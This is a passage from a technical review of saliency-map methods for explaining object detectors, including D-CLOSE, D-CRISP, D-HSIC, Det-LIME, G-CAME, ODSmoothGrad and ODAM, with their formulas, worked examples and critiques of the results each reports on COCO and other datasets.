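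A single segmentation, like a single grid, suits only objects of a certain size. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with D-CLOSE, which uses five segmentations, with 150, 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 superpixels. D-CLOSE draws 800 masks at each level, scores them exactly as D-RISE does and makes one map per level. It then adds two steps.

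D-CLOSE first applies density normalisation, dividing each pixel's value by the sum of all mask values at that pixel. This correction would have separated pixel A from the third pixel in the example above.

The second step merges the five maps S₁ to S₅ one after another:

A₁ = (S₁ + S₂) × S₂, and then Aₖ = (Aₖ₋₁ + Sₖ₊₁) × Sₖ₊₁ up to A₄

The repeated multiplication greatly increases the contrast and removes most of the baseline saliency in the D-RISE map. A pixel with a value of 0.8 at every level ends up at 2.22, while a pixel with 0.4 ends up at 0.27, so a twofold difference becomes an eightfold one.

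The maps look much cleaner as a result, but they may not contain much more information. When Truong and colleagues added only the merging step, the share of heat inside the annotated box rose from 12.3% to 32.5% for YOLOX on COCO, while the insertion score minus the deletion score rose only from 87.3% to 88.1%. The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the pixels, so merging evidently changed the contrast far more than the ranking. D-CLOSE was also faster than D-RISE, at 70 seconds per object against 99, largely because it used 4,000 masks instead of 5,000.

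D-MFPP, which Andres and colleagues introduced in 2024, is simpler. It draws masks from several levels of superpixels and adds them up with D-RISE's weights, without the merging. On the workspace pictures it reached a perfect pointing game score with only 500 masks, while D-RISE scored 0.91. D-RISE caught up in other respects as the number of masks grew, and with 10,000 it was ahead on a deletion test that counts only boxes overlapping the target, at 0.039 against 0.047 (lower is better). Andres and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that group important and unimportant pixels, which D-RISE can separate once it has enough masks to average out its noise. Their version of the weights drops the class term here too, so a box that changes from "human" to "gripper" without moving keeps its full score. The map therefore explains why the detector found something in that place, but not why it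 chose the label.

### Mixing both kinds of mask

Andres and Del Ser (2025) combined the two kinds of mask in *D-CRISP* to get the precision of one and the stability of the other. D-CRISP generates a share α of its masks from the random grid and the rest from superpixels, then weights and adds them as D-RISE does. They tested it with YOLOv8 on the COCO validation images and also measured the effect of reducing the number of masks from 5,000 to 500.

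| Method (YOLOv8, COCO, 2025) | Pointing game, 5,000 masks | Pointing game, 500 masks |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.911 | 0.736 |
| D-CRISP, 75% random masks | 0.968 | 0.819 |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 0.974 | 0.915 |
| D-MFPP | 0.984 | 0.968 |

The larger the share of superpixel masks a method used, the better it scored and the less it lost. D-MFPP did better with 500 masks than D-RISE with 5,000. Hiding a whole part of an object changes the score more than hiding a random square, so fewer masks are enough to detect the effect. Random masks seem to add nothing on this measure, since D-MFPP uses none and came first. They helped slightly on insertion, where D-CRISP with 25% random masks scored best, by 0.859 to 0.858.

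One of the example images is a better argument for random masks. YOLOv8 detected a person's reflection in a mirror. D-RISE highlighted the head, while the superpixel methods tended to highlight the entire mirror, although the reflection filled less than about a third of it. The segmentation presumably followed the mirror's frame, and these methods can't distinguish between parts of the same superpixel.

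Andres and Del Ser also present D-CRISP as a way to save time, because random masks do not depend on the image. A set of 5,000 takes about 78 seconds to generate and can be reused for every later image, whereas superpixel masks must be generated for each one. The saving is smaller than it sounds because their timings leave out the detector runs, and D-CRISP needs as many of those as D-RISE does. The best setting also takes three quarters of its masks from superpixels, so most masks must still be made for each new image.

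### Getting more out of each run

D-HSIC reduces the number of detector runs. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, kept D-RISE's similarity score and a grid of random patches but replaced the weighted sum with a test of statistical dependence. If hiding a patch has no influence on the score, the patch is unimportant. The more strongly the score depends on whether a patch is hidden, the higher the patch's value in the map.

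The measure they use is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For one patch and n masks, the estimate is:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables with one entry for every pair of masks. An entry in K is high if both masks show the patch or both hide it, and low otherwise. An entry in L is high if the two masks led to similar scores. H subtracts the averages from the tables. HSIC is therefore large when masks that treat the patch alike also tend to produce similar scores, and approaches zero when they don't.

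This can reveal effects that an average hides. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when a patch is visible, but either 0 or 1, with equal probability, when it is hidden. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so D-RISE would find no effect, while HSIC would be well above zero. Such cases are probably rare in detection, and the main benefit is speed. With YOLOv4 on 1,000 COCO images, D-HSIC took 34 seconds per image, against 155 for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. D-HSIC was better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634) but worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074), so the two methods are about equally faithful by these tests.

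HSIC has no sign, however, so a patch that lowers the score when visible appears as bright in the map as one that raises it equally strongly. In a D-RISE map, a patch that lowers the score would be darker than the background. Readers of a D-HSIC map can't tell whether a bright region helps or hurts the detection without hiding it and running the detector again.

The same measure can also give the joint effect of two patches, which is the HSIC of the pair minus that of each patch alone. For an image classifier shown a photograph of a puma, Novello and colleagues found that the whiskers on the two sides of the face had a joint effect of 9.2, more than the 8.2 of the most important single patch. A heat map cannot show joint effects because it gives each region a single value.

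### One map for a whole colony

Det-LIME tackles images with many small objects. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, developed it for drone photographs of seals and penguins. Like SODEx it hides superpixels and fits LIME's linear model, but it handles all the detections of one class together. For each animal, it looks for the best box of the same class that overlaps the original one sufficiently, and scores it as:

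min(p, 0.95) × (0.7 + 0.3 × IoU)

Here p is the confidence of the new box. Position matters much less than in D-RISE. If the IoU drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the D-RISE score falls by 44% and this one by 12%. This makes sense for small animals, whose IoU drops sharply when a box moves by a few pixels.

Det-LIME then adds up the scores of all the animals and fits a single linear model to the total, so each superpixel gets one coefficient for the whole group. To turn this into a map for each animal, Det-LIME multiplies the coefficient by the fraction of the superpixel that lies inside the animal's box and by a factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the box. At the corners, this factor is 22% of its value at the centre.

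On the seal photographs, with Faster R-CNN as the detector, the map's highest point lay inside the annotated box for 92% of the seals. The best of three LIME versions reached 31%, but the LIME versions explained only one animal per image. For the animals that both methods explained, the figures were 96% and 52%.

Most of this advantage may come from the formula. Det-LIME multiplies its map by the position of the box, so the map will usually peak inside the box, whatever parts of the image the detector used. The linear model does not distinguish between the animals, so the separation between neighbours comes from the geometry of the boxes and not from the detector's behaviour. A superpixel that doesn't touch any box gets a value of zero, even if hiding it would make the detector miss every seal in the picture. Zhou, Johnston and Bent recommend the maps for finding out whether a detector relies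 on the animal or on its habitat, but Det-LIME can show habitat only where a superpixel reaches into a box.

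## Weighting the map by position: G-CAME

G-CAME starts from a Grad-CAM map, which highlights every object of a class, and uses a Gaussian to fade the map with distance from the one object being explained. G-CAME runs the detector once, while D-RISE runs it thousands of times. *G-CAME* described the method in 2023 for the one-stage detector YOLOX, with a variant for Faster R-CNN. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented it again at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer*.

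### From a class score to a map of one object

YOLOX predicts boxes in three branches, each with its own grid. In every branch, the last feature maps for classification (256 of them in the large version, YOLOX-l) pass through a 1 × 1 convolution, a layer that computes each output cell from the same cell of its input. The results are the class scores. G-CAME uses the feature maps just before this layer:

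1. Take the class score S of the target box and compute its gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) at every cell of every feature map. Because of the 1 × 1 convolution, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the cell that predicted the box. Call this cell (i₀, j₀).
2. Average the gradient of each feature map over all its cells to get a weight αₖ, as in Grad-CAM.
3. Separate the feature maps with positive weights from those with negative weights.
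4. Multiply each weighted feature map, cell by cell, by a Gaussian that equals 1 at (i₀, j₀) and falls towards 0 further away: gₖ(i, j) = exp(−[(i − i₀)² + (j − j₀)²] / (2σₖ²)).
5. Add up each group, subtract the negative group from the positive one, set negative results to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

In one line, with Σ₊ for the sum over the positive group and Σ₋ for the sum over the negative group:

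M(i, j) = ReLU(Σ₊ gₖ(i, j) αₖ Aₖ(i, j) − Σ₋ gₖ(i, j) αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

On the earlier grid with two people three cells apart, a Gaussian centered on the left person with a σ of 1.1 cells leaves that person's value at 0.25 and reduces the right person's from 0.25 to about 0.006.

The minus sign in this formula is ambiguous. In the negative group, αₖ is already below zero, so subtracting the product makes the map brighter. Suppose one feature contributes 0.24 at some cell and another contributes −0.10. Read literally, the formula gives 0.34, and a feature that counts against "dog" appears as evidence for it. If αₖ is the weight's absolute value, the result is 0.14. The 2023 paper supports the second reading, since it describes negative weights as reducing the target score. The ReLU would also have almost nothing to remove if every term were positive. But under the second reading, splitting the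 weights into two groups changes nothing, because Grad-CAM's single sum already counts negative weights against the score.

In YOLOX, the weights also contain very little information about the individual object. The raw class score is a weighted sum of the 256 activations in one cell, and the layer uses the same 256 weights at every cell. So the gradient is the same, apart from scale, for every person that a branch detects, and so is the Grad-CAM map before the Gaussian is applied. As with YOLOv3, that map amounts to the detector's "person" score at each position. The final maps for two people differ only because of the Gaussian.

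### The width of the Gaussian

The width σ determines how much of the image the map can show. G-CAME computes it separately for each feature map:

σ = R × log S × 3 / ⌊(√(h × w) − 1) / 2⌋

R is the logarithm of the absolute value of the average gradient. S = √((H × W) / (h × w)) is the ratio of the image size (H × W pixels) to the feature map size (h × w cells). The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The last factor comes from a rule of thumb that a Gaussian needs a window of about three σ on either side of its centre. G-CAME uses the inverse of that rule, so a finer grid gets a narrower Gaussian.

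For an average gradient of 0.001, a 640 × 640 pixel image and an 80 × 80 feature map, R = log 0.001 = −6.91, S = 8 and log S = 2.08. The last factor is 3/39, or 0.077. The product is −1.1, and the minus sign has no effect because the Gaussian contains only σ². The width is therefore about 1.1 cells, or 9 pixels. A cell next to the centre keeps 66% of its value, one two steps away keeps 19%, and one three steps away keeps 2.5%.

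These figures assume natural logarithms. The papers write "log" without a base, but the experiments used PyTorch, whose log function is the natural logarithm. With base 10, the width would be 0.2 cells, and almost nothing outside the central cell would remain.

The same calculation for the two coarser grids of YOLOX gives very different widths:

| Feature map (640 × 640 image, average gradient 0.001) | Pixels per cell | σ in cells | σ in pixels |
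|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80 | 8 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 40 × 40 | 16 | 3.0 | 48 |
| 20 × 20 | 32 | 8.0 | 255 |

The formula does not use the predicted box's width or height. In their conference slides, Nguyen and colleagues say that a suitable σ should make the map capture the object's size. Size can only have an indirect effect, through YOLOX's tendency to detect small objects on the fine grid and large ones on the coarse grid. Within a branch, a 20-pixel object and a 60-pixel one get the same Gaussian if their gradients are equal.

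This also limits what G-CAME can explain. If YOLOX draws a box twice as wide as the dog inside it, the map is the same as for a correct box with the same class score from the same cell. The method targets only the class score, although *G-CAME* presents the method as explaining both the classification and the localisation of an object.

The Gaussian fades little across the coarsest grid, which is only 20 cells wide. If the software follows the printed formula, a second object eight cells (256 pixels) away keeps at least half of its brightness in the saliency map. G-CAME would then separate small neighbouring objects well and large ones poorly, whereas D-RISE has the most trouble with small ones.

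It is also odd that weaker gradients produce wider Gaussians, since the 2023 paper describes R as the importance of the feature map's gradient. This happens because the logarithm of a small number is large and negative. Lowering the average gradient from 0.001 to 0.0001 increases σ from 1.1 to 1.5 cells on the fine grid. This probably does little harm in practice, since a feature map with a weak gradient also gets a small weight.

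### The variant for Faster R-CNN

In Faster R-CNN, the class score depends on all the features under a proposal, so its gradient is nonzero at many cells. G-CAME therefore centres the Gaussian on the cell with the largest gradient, assuming that relevant features lie around it. The other steps stay the same.

The feature maps come from the detector's feature pyramid network, which produces grids at several resolutions for objects of different sizes. Nguyen and colleagues chose these layers because they are the last in the feature extractor to retain spatial positions.

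This variant centers the Gaussian where the gradient is largest, so the Gaussian's position depends more on the model than it does in the YOLOX version. If the class score is most sensitive to a dog's head, the Gaussian moves to the head. But when two distant cells have nearly equal gradients, say at the front and back wheels of a bus, a small change to the image could move the whole map from one to the other. Using only the largest value also ignores strong negative gradients, and because each feature map has its own gradient, the peaks may be in different places. SSGrad-CAM avoids choosing a single peak by using the gradient's magnitude at every position.

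The papers show example maps for Faster R-CNN, but their tables of results cover only YOLOX.

### Results against D-RISE

*G-CAME* compares the method with D-RISE on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, using YOLOX-l. D-RISE used its usual 16 × 16 grid and 4,000 masks.

| Measure (YOLOX-l, COCO, 2023) | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Heat inside the object's box | 18.4% | 67.1% |
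| Pointing game, tiny objects | 0.127 | 0.158 |
| Heat inside the box, tiny objects | 0.9% | 26.1% |
| Confidence drop (higher is better) | 42.3% | 36.8% |
| Information drop (lower is better) | 31.58% | 29.15% |
| Running time | 252 s | 0.435 s |

D-RISE's figure of 18.4% is close to the 17.4% that Zhao and Chan measured on FCOS, so the comparison looks fair on that measure. But D-RISE's pointing game score is lower than the 0.97 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported on YOLOv3, so part of G-CAME's lead in the pointing game may depend on the detector or on how each team chose its detections.

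A tiny object is one whose box covers at most 0.5% of the image, which is 2,048 pixels or a square of about 45 × 45. COCO's validation images contain more than 8,000 of them. A uniform map would put at most 0.5% of its heat inside such a box, so D-RISE, at 0.9%, did little better. The gap between the two methods on tiny objects is much smaller in the pointing game. The tiny-object scores in that test count all the pixels that share the highest value instead of only one, so they are not comparable with the overall scores. Even so, G-CAME's 0.158 is poor for a method that places its Gaussian on the object.

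G-CAME is much faster than D-RISE, but its advantage shrinks as the user explains more objects in an image, because D-RISE can reuse its detector runs for every detection while G-CAME repeats its steps for each one. With seven objects, about the COCO average, G-CAME would need 3 seconds, which is still about 80 times faster than D-RISE. G-CAME's running time also grows with the number of feature maps.

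D-RISE scored best on the confidence drop, the only measure in the table of how much the detection depends on the highlighted pixels. The test keeps the highest-valued 20% of pixels in the map M, sets the rest of M to zero and changes the image I to I × (1 − M) + μ × M, where μ is the image's mean value. A pixel with a map value of 1 becomes the average colour, and one with 0.5 moves halfway to it. YOLOX then runs on the changed image, and the test takes the new box that best overlaps the original and multiplies its class score by the IoU of the two boxes. The confidence drop is the average percentage by which this product falls below the original score.

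Since the map values control how strongly each pixel changes, the test favours maps that stay bright over a large area. G-CAME's values fall off quickly around a small object, so the altered image may keep much of it, while a D-RISE map has a high baseline almost everywhere. The information drop, which uses the altered image's compressed file size to estimate how much information was removed, gives a rough check on this. D-RISE did remove slightly more information, but it also lowered the confidence by 1.34 points for every point removed, against 1.26 for G-CAME, so removing more of the image does not seem to explain its whole advantage.

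### How much of the localisation is built in

The pointing game and the share of heat inside the box both give higher scores to maps that concentrate on the object. G-CAME multiplies its map by a function that is highest at the cell where the detector found the object, so its high scores are partly a result of its design, as they are for Det-LIME. In their slides, Nguyen and colleagues class these two measures as tests of plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations, and use the confidence drop and information drop to test faithfulness. By that division, G-CAME's largest gains are in plausibility and are weak evidence that its maps show what YOLOX used.

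Scoring the same Gaussian at the same cell, without the feature maps, would show how much of G-CAME's score comes from the Gaussian. The 2023 paper does not report this baseline, but the printed formula allows a rough estimate. A Gaussian with a σ of 9 pixels has about 55% of its total inside a centred box of 20 × 20 pixels, and 98% inside one of 45 × 45 pixels. G-CAME's 26.1% on tiny objects is lower than both figures, so it is not evidence that the feature maps helped the map land on the object. The score may be lower because the real Gaussians were wider or many boxes were smaller.

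Large objects are a better test of how much the feature maps contribute. A Gaussian with a σ of 255 pixels, centred in a 300 × 300 pixel box in the middle of the image, has only about a third of its total inside the box, compared with 22% for a uniform map. If G-CAME reaches two thirds on such objects, much of that must come from the feature maps. The paper gives only the average over all sizes, so we can't tell how much they contribute.

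The baseline would be even more useful for interpreting the confidence drop, because covering the middle of an object usually makes a detector less confident, whichever method chose the pixels. If a bare Gaussian also lowered YOLOX's confidence by about 37%, this test would show no benefit from G-CAME's feature maps. If the drop were only 20%, the difference of about 17 points would be a reasonable measure of what the feature maps add.

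### What the map leaves out

A G-CAME map of a small object cannot show distant context. On the fine grid, a region 50 pixels from the centre keeps less than a millionth of its value. If YOLOX recognises a far-off traffic light partly from the pole below it, the pole can strongly affect the class score and still be missing from the map. The map would look the same if the detector had used only the light.

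A wider Gaussian would not solve this in YOLOX. The underlying map shows the class score at each position, so the bright areas away from the target are other places that score highly as a traffic light, and the pole is not one of them. The pole affects the target's score through the one cell that predicts the box, but G-CAME does not trace how that cell got its values. It fills in the surroundings with the activations of neighbouring cells. This is a sensible guess about where the evidence lies, because those cells cover overlapping patches and often belong to the same object.

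In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a person with a surfboard, D-RISE's map for the surfboard also covered the person, and its map for the person covered the board. *G-CAME* treats this as a bias of D-RISE and suggests that the coarse grid may be to blame, which is plausible for small overlapping objects. But people often appear with surfboards in photographs, and YOLOX may well have learned to recognise the board partly from its rider, as YOLOv3 apparently learned to find sinks from their taps. If so, G-CAME's cleaner map leaves out part of the explanation. Hiding the person and running YOLOX again would show whether the detection of the board in that picture depended on the rider.

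G-CAME is useful because users often want to know quickly which object a map refers to. In another of the paper's examples, D-RISE produces nearly identical maps for two small traffic lights, while G-CAME produces a distinct map for each. People are also more likely to examine maps in bulk if the method is fast. At the published running times, explaining seven objects in each of 100 images would take about five minutes with G-CAME and seven hours with D-RISE.

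This is a good reason to use G-CAME for browsing detections, though the detector's box already shows which object is meant. A map can also show how the evidence is spread inside the box and whether any of it lies outside. G-CAME may help show the spread on larger objects, where the Gaussian is wide enough for the feature maps to shape the result. It is a poor choice for an engineer who suspects that a detector relies on the surrounding water to detect boats, because the map will show the boat whether or not that is true.

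## Following the gradient of each output: ODSmoothGrad and ODAM

A G-CAME map explains only the class score of a detection. ODSmoothGrad and ODAM can also explain the box's position, because they can follow the gradient of any number in the detector's output back through the network. ODSmoothGrad follows the gradient all the way to the pixels, which produces detailed but noisy maps. ODAM stops at the feature maps, so its maps are coarser and cleaner.

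### Averaging over noisy copies

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a network's output can fluctuate at that scale even while it rises overall. Suppose a score depends on the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 to 1, as x + 0.1 sin(100x). The score rises by about 1 over the full range, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A map made from such slopes looks speckled because each pixel's value depends on where its brightness falls within a fluctuation.

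*SmoothGrad* (2017), a method for image classifiers, reduces this noise by adding more. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, computes a map M for every copy and averages them:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) Σ M(image + noise)

With a noise level σ of 0.05, the average slope in the example tends towards 1, the overall trend, as the number of copies grows. Averaging only 20 copies leaves much of the noise in place, with a typical error of about 1.6.

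ODSmoothGrad applies this to detectors in five steps:

1. Add noise to the image and run the detector.
2. For every detection, compute the gradient of the class score and of each of the four box coordinates with respect to every pixel.
3. Take absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. This gives five maps per detection.
4. Match the detections between copies, treating two boxes as the same object if their IoU reaches 0.7.
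5. Average each of the five maps over the matched copies.

Gwon and Howell used 20 copies and a σ of 0.05. They do not give the unit, but if σ is a fraction of the brightness range, it equals about 13 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image.

Because step 3 uses absolute values, slopes of −9 and 11 no longer partly cancel when averaged, and the average in the example tends towards 6.4 instead of 1. The map shows how strongly the output reacts to small changes at a pixel, which may differ from the effect of darkening that pixel. For box edges, absolute values have an advantage over Grad-CAM's ReLU because the map includes pixels that push the edge in either direction, although it doesn't show which direction.

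The matching in step 4 is necessary because noise can shift boxes or change their order in the output. It is stricter for small objects. A 100 × 100 pixel box still matches after a sideways shift of 17 pixels, while a 20 × 20 box no longer matches after a shift of four. If ODSmoothGrad drops the unmatched copies, it loses those in which noise moved the box furthest, which may be the most informative for an edge map.

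SmoothGrad's sampling can add its own noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that some noisy copies contain values outside the valid range, such as a black pixel that becomes darker than black. In its experiment with classifier maps, this accounted for up to 12.62% of the sampling. The share depends on σ, so it may be lower for ODSmoothGrad.

The amount of computation grows with the number of detections. An image with seven objects requires 20 detector runs and 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 gradients. This is more computation than G-CAME requires but far less than masking, at least for an image with few objects.

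### Raw scores or final outputs

Gwon and Howell built two versions of the method. The first works on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with anchors. It selects the anchors with high class scores and starts each gradient from the logit, the raw class score before the network turns it into a probability. It can also explain classes that the detector did not choose. But the code has to find the right anchor inside RetinaNet, so every other detector would need its own version.

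The general version starts from the final boxes and scores returned by Detectron2, an open-source library of detectors. These have the same format for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, so the same code can produce saliency maps for both.

Using the probability instead of the logit changes the class map. When a detector computes a probability p from a single logit, the gradient of p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every pixel within one noisy copy of the image, so it does not change that copy's pattern. It does change how much each copy contributes to the average. The factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a copy with p = 0.9 counts about nine times as much as one with p = 0.99. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities also add up to 1, so a pixel that lowers the logit for "cat" raises the probability of "dog" and can appear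 in the dog's map.

Gwon and Howell acknowledge that the general version departs from the usual practice of starting at the logit, but they found its averaged maps clearer than single maps from the RetinaNet version. The two sets of maps differed in both starting point and averaging. The averaging probably explains the improvement, since its purpose is to reduce speckle.

### Do the edge maps fall on the right edges?

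To validate the method, Gwon and Howell checked whether the map for each edge lies on the matching side of the object. They used a random set of COCO classes, with RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN as the detectors, and kept only detections with a class score above 0.9. They blurred each map and turned it into a mask of all pixels above 32% of the highest value. They then cut the annotated outline of the object into thirds, horizontally for the left and right edges and vertically for the top and bottom, and calculated:

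intersection over foreground = mask area inside the third / total mask area

A left-edge mask spread evenly over a rectangular object would score one third in each of the object's left, middle and right thirds, while one entirely in the left third would score 1 there and 0 in the middle. Gwon and Howell used the middle third as the background for comparison.

They show the spread of scores for each edge in violin plots and report a significant overlap between the masks and the matching thirds, but give no averages in the text. The overlap is reasonable evidence that the gradients of different coordinates carry different spatial information, which a single class map could not provide.

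Passing the thirds test does not show that the detector relies on the highlighted pixels. Gwon and Howell ran no deletion or insertion test, and a method that marked the outline nearest to each edge of the box would pass the thirds test without using the detector's weights. The test also penalises saliency outside the object, but a detector may well find the left edge of a dog by its contrast with the grass beside it, and a faithful map would then include some of the grass. Gwon and Howell attribute some low scores to imperfect outlines and others to features that do not belong to the detected class. Those features might be errors in the map or context that the detector used.

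Gwon and Howell tested only confident detections and did not measure whether the edge maps explain why a box has shifted, so the test leaves out much of the method's intended use.

### ODAM: a weight for every position and channel

ODAM avoids pixel-level noise by working with feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, but keeps the gradient at each position. Zhao and Chan start from the assumption that any output Y of one detection is a weighted sum of all activations, with a separate weight for every cell of every feature map:

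Y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

Each product is then that cell's contribution to Y. ODAM estimates the weights from the gradient Gₖ = ∂Y/∂Aₖ, smooths them and adds up the products:

M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(Gₖ)(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j))

Φ is a small Gaussian blur whose size depends on the size of the detected object. Without it, the formula would be the same as HiResCAM's. Detectors are not linear, so the products only approximate the contributions.

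The table uses the earlier grid with two people to explain the left person's class score. To keep the arithmetic simple, the blur runs only along the row and gives each cell half of its own gradient plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

| | Cell 1 (left person) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (right person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Gradient of the left person's score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
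| Smoothed gradient | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| ODAM: smoothed gradient × activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the left person lights up, whereas Grad-CAM gave both people the same value. A wider Gaussian blur of 1.5 cells would give the right person about 14% of the left person's value. Because the blur grows with the object, large objects that are close together are the most likely to appear in each other's maps.

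In FCOS, Zhao and Chan take the feature maps from the feature pyramid, several layers before the output. The gradient there covers a patch of cells, whereas at the last layer it would cover only one, making a HiResCAM map useless. But most of the gradient still lies near the cell that made the prediction, so the map can hardly show distant context, even if that context had already influenced the features in the patch. When Zhao and Chan compared layers, the pyramid produced smoother and more concentrated maps than the backbone, the part of the network before it, so some of ODAM's tidiness comes from the choice of layer.

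The same formula works for the edges of the box. In Zhao and Chan's examples, class maps concentrate on the central parts of an object and edge maps on its extremities. Zhao and Chan also reversed the sign of the gradient to find the features that shrink an FCOS box, which tended to lie further inside the object. An engineer can therefore map the features that push an edge outwards separately from those that hold it back. ODSmoothGrad does not allow this because it takes absolute values.

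### ODAM's results on FCOS

Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO with FCOS, using only objects whose predicted box had an IoU above 0.9 with the annotated box. D-RISE used 5,000 masks. All figures are percentages except those in the last row.

| Measure (FCOS, COCO, 2023) | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, boxes | 26.7 | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| Heat inside the object's box | 20.7 | 17.4 | 73.1 |
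| Leakage onto other objects, boxes | 77.0 | 71.0 | 34.8 |
| Leakage onto other objects, outlines | 72.7 | 66.3 | 19.5 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Time per explanation | – | about 3 minutes per image | about 2 ms |

Leakage is the share of on-object heat that falls on objects other than the target. ODAM's leakage drops from 34.8% to 19.5% when Zhao and Chan measure it with object outlines instead of boxes, so much of the apparent leakage was on the target itself, where another object's box overlapped it.

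ODAM's lead is largest in localisation. On CrowdHuman, where D-RISE almost always missed the target, the highest point of ODAM's map lay inside the target's box 95.5% of the time. Leakage onto other people was far lower than for D-RISE, but still 56.9%.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. ODAM beat D-RISE by seven points on insertion but by less than one on deletion. Both tests tracked the detection's confidence score, which is what ODAM explained, while D-RISE explained its combined score for box and class. This gives ODAM the same kind of advantage that D-RISE had over Grad-CAM on YOLOv3. The tests also included only very well-placed boxes, so they don't show how ODAM performs on poorly placed ones.

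The 2 milliseconds appear to cover only the explanation. In a separate comparison with Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, an older dataset of everyday photographs, ODAM took 0.21 seconds per prediction, including the detector run, on an older graphics card. BBAM, which searches for the smallest mask that preserves a detection, took 81 seconds. ODAM also scored higher on insertion (58.0 against 48.7) and slightly better on deletion, where lower is better (26.0 against 27.5). For a horse, BBAM marked only the ears and mouth, while ODAM marked most of the head. BBAM's map is sparse because the method searches for a small mask, so the two maps need not contradict each other.

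### SSGrad-CAM and a less favourable test

SSGrad-CAM adds position information to Grad-CAM's averaged weights, which places it between Grad-CAM and ODAM. On the two-person grid, it gives 0.25 to the left person and 0 to the right. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (2025) still lists it, alongside D-RISE and ODAM, among the notable methods for detectors.

SSGrad-CAM and ODAM treat the sign of a gradient differently. If a feature has a gradient of 0.5 at one cell and −0.3 at another, the average is positive, so SSGrad-CAM counts the feature as supporting evidence at both cells, whereas ODAM subtracts it at the second.

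Averaging also gives little weight to features that matter in only a few cells. A feature with a gradient of 0.5 in eight of 16 cells and zero in the rest gets a weight of 0.25, but if only two cells have that gradient, the weight is 0.06. Yamauchi's SSGrad-CAM++ corrects this by replacing the average with Grad-CAM++'s weighted sum of positive gradients, adapted to the region under the proposal. On a teddy bear, SSGrad-CAM highlighted little besides the area around the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears.

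Yamauchi's tests on Faster R-CNN included ODAM. Deletion and insertion here track the class probability.

| Method (Faster R-CNN, COCO, 2024) | Pointing game, boxes | Heat inside the box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.649 | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.853 |
| D-RISE, 1,000 masks | 0.624 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.781 |
| ODAM | 0.916 | 0.737 | 0.113 | 0.745 |
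| SSGrad-CAM | 0.911 | 0.726 | 0.071 | 0.916 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.981 | 0.743 | 0.055 | 0.942 |

ODAM's pointing game score is almost the same as on FCOS, but it no longer has an advantage in faithfulness, so a map that separates objects well does not necessarily rank the pixels well. Grad-CAM++ beat ODAM on both deletion and insertion, even though only 15% of the heat in the Grad-CAM++ map was inside the box. Even D-RISE, with relatively few masks, did better on insertion. Yamauchi observes that ODAM tends to highlight only part of the important region. This would hurt it on insertion, because a detector can recognise an object only when enough of it is visible.

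SSGrad-CAM++ has the best scores in the table, but they come from its own paper and cover only one detector. Its lead over ODAM on insertion is large enough to justify testing the method on one-stage models.

### Three uses of a Gaussian

ODSmoothGrad, ODAM and G-CAME all use a Gaussian, for quite different purposes.

| Method | What the Gaussian does | Effect of making it wider |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and ODSmoothGrad | Supplies the random noise added to the pixels before the detector runs | Averages over images less like the original, in which the box may move or disappear |
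| ODAM | Blurs the gradient before multiplying it by the activations | Spreads weight to nearby cells and eventually to nearby objects |
| G-CAME | Fades the map with distance from one chosen cell | Leaves more of the surroundings visible |

The difference matters when reading localisation scores. *G-CAME* imposes a position on a map that would otherwise cover every object of the class. ODAM blurs a gradient that already varies by location, so without the blur its map would be rougher but would still separate the two people on the grid.

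### Training the detector to separate objects

ODAM maps still leak in crowds, so Zhao and Chan also tried changing the detector. ODAM-Train computes a map for every proposal that matches a real object during training and compares the maps by cosine similarity. It adds two penalties to the detector's usual training loss. For each object, H* is the map of the proposal that fits it best:

- Consistency: −log cos(H*, H) for every other proposal on the same object.
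- Separation: −log(1 − cos(H*, H)) for every proposal on a different object.

If two maps have a similarity of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when they belong to the same person and 2.3 when they belong to different people. Training therefore makes the maps of neighbouring people less similar.

On CrowdHuman, leakage fell from 56.9% to 51.3%, and FCOS was about as accurate as before with ordinary non-maximum suppression. On COCO, however, deletion worsened from 72.7% to 74.5% and insertion from 50.3% to 46.7%. Zhao and Chan see this as a trade-off, because a map that separates objects very clearly has to leave out context, even when the detector uses it.

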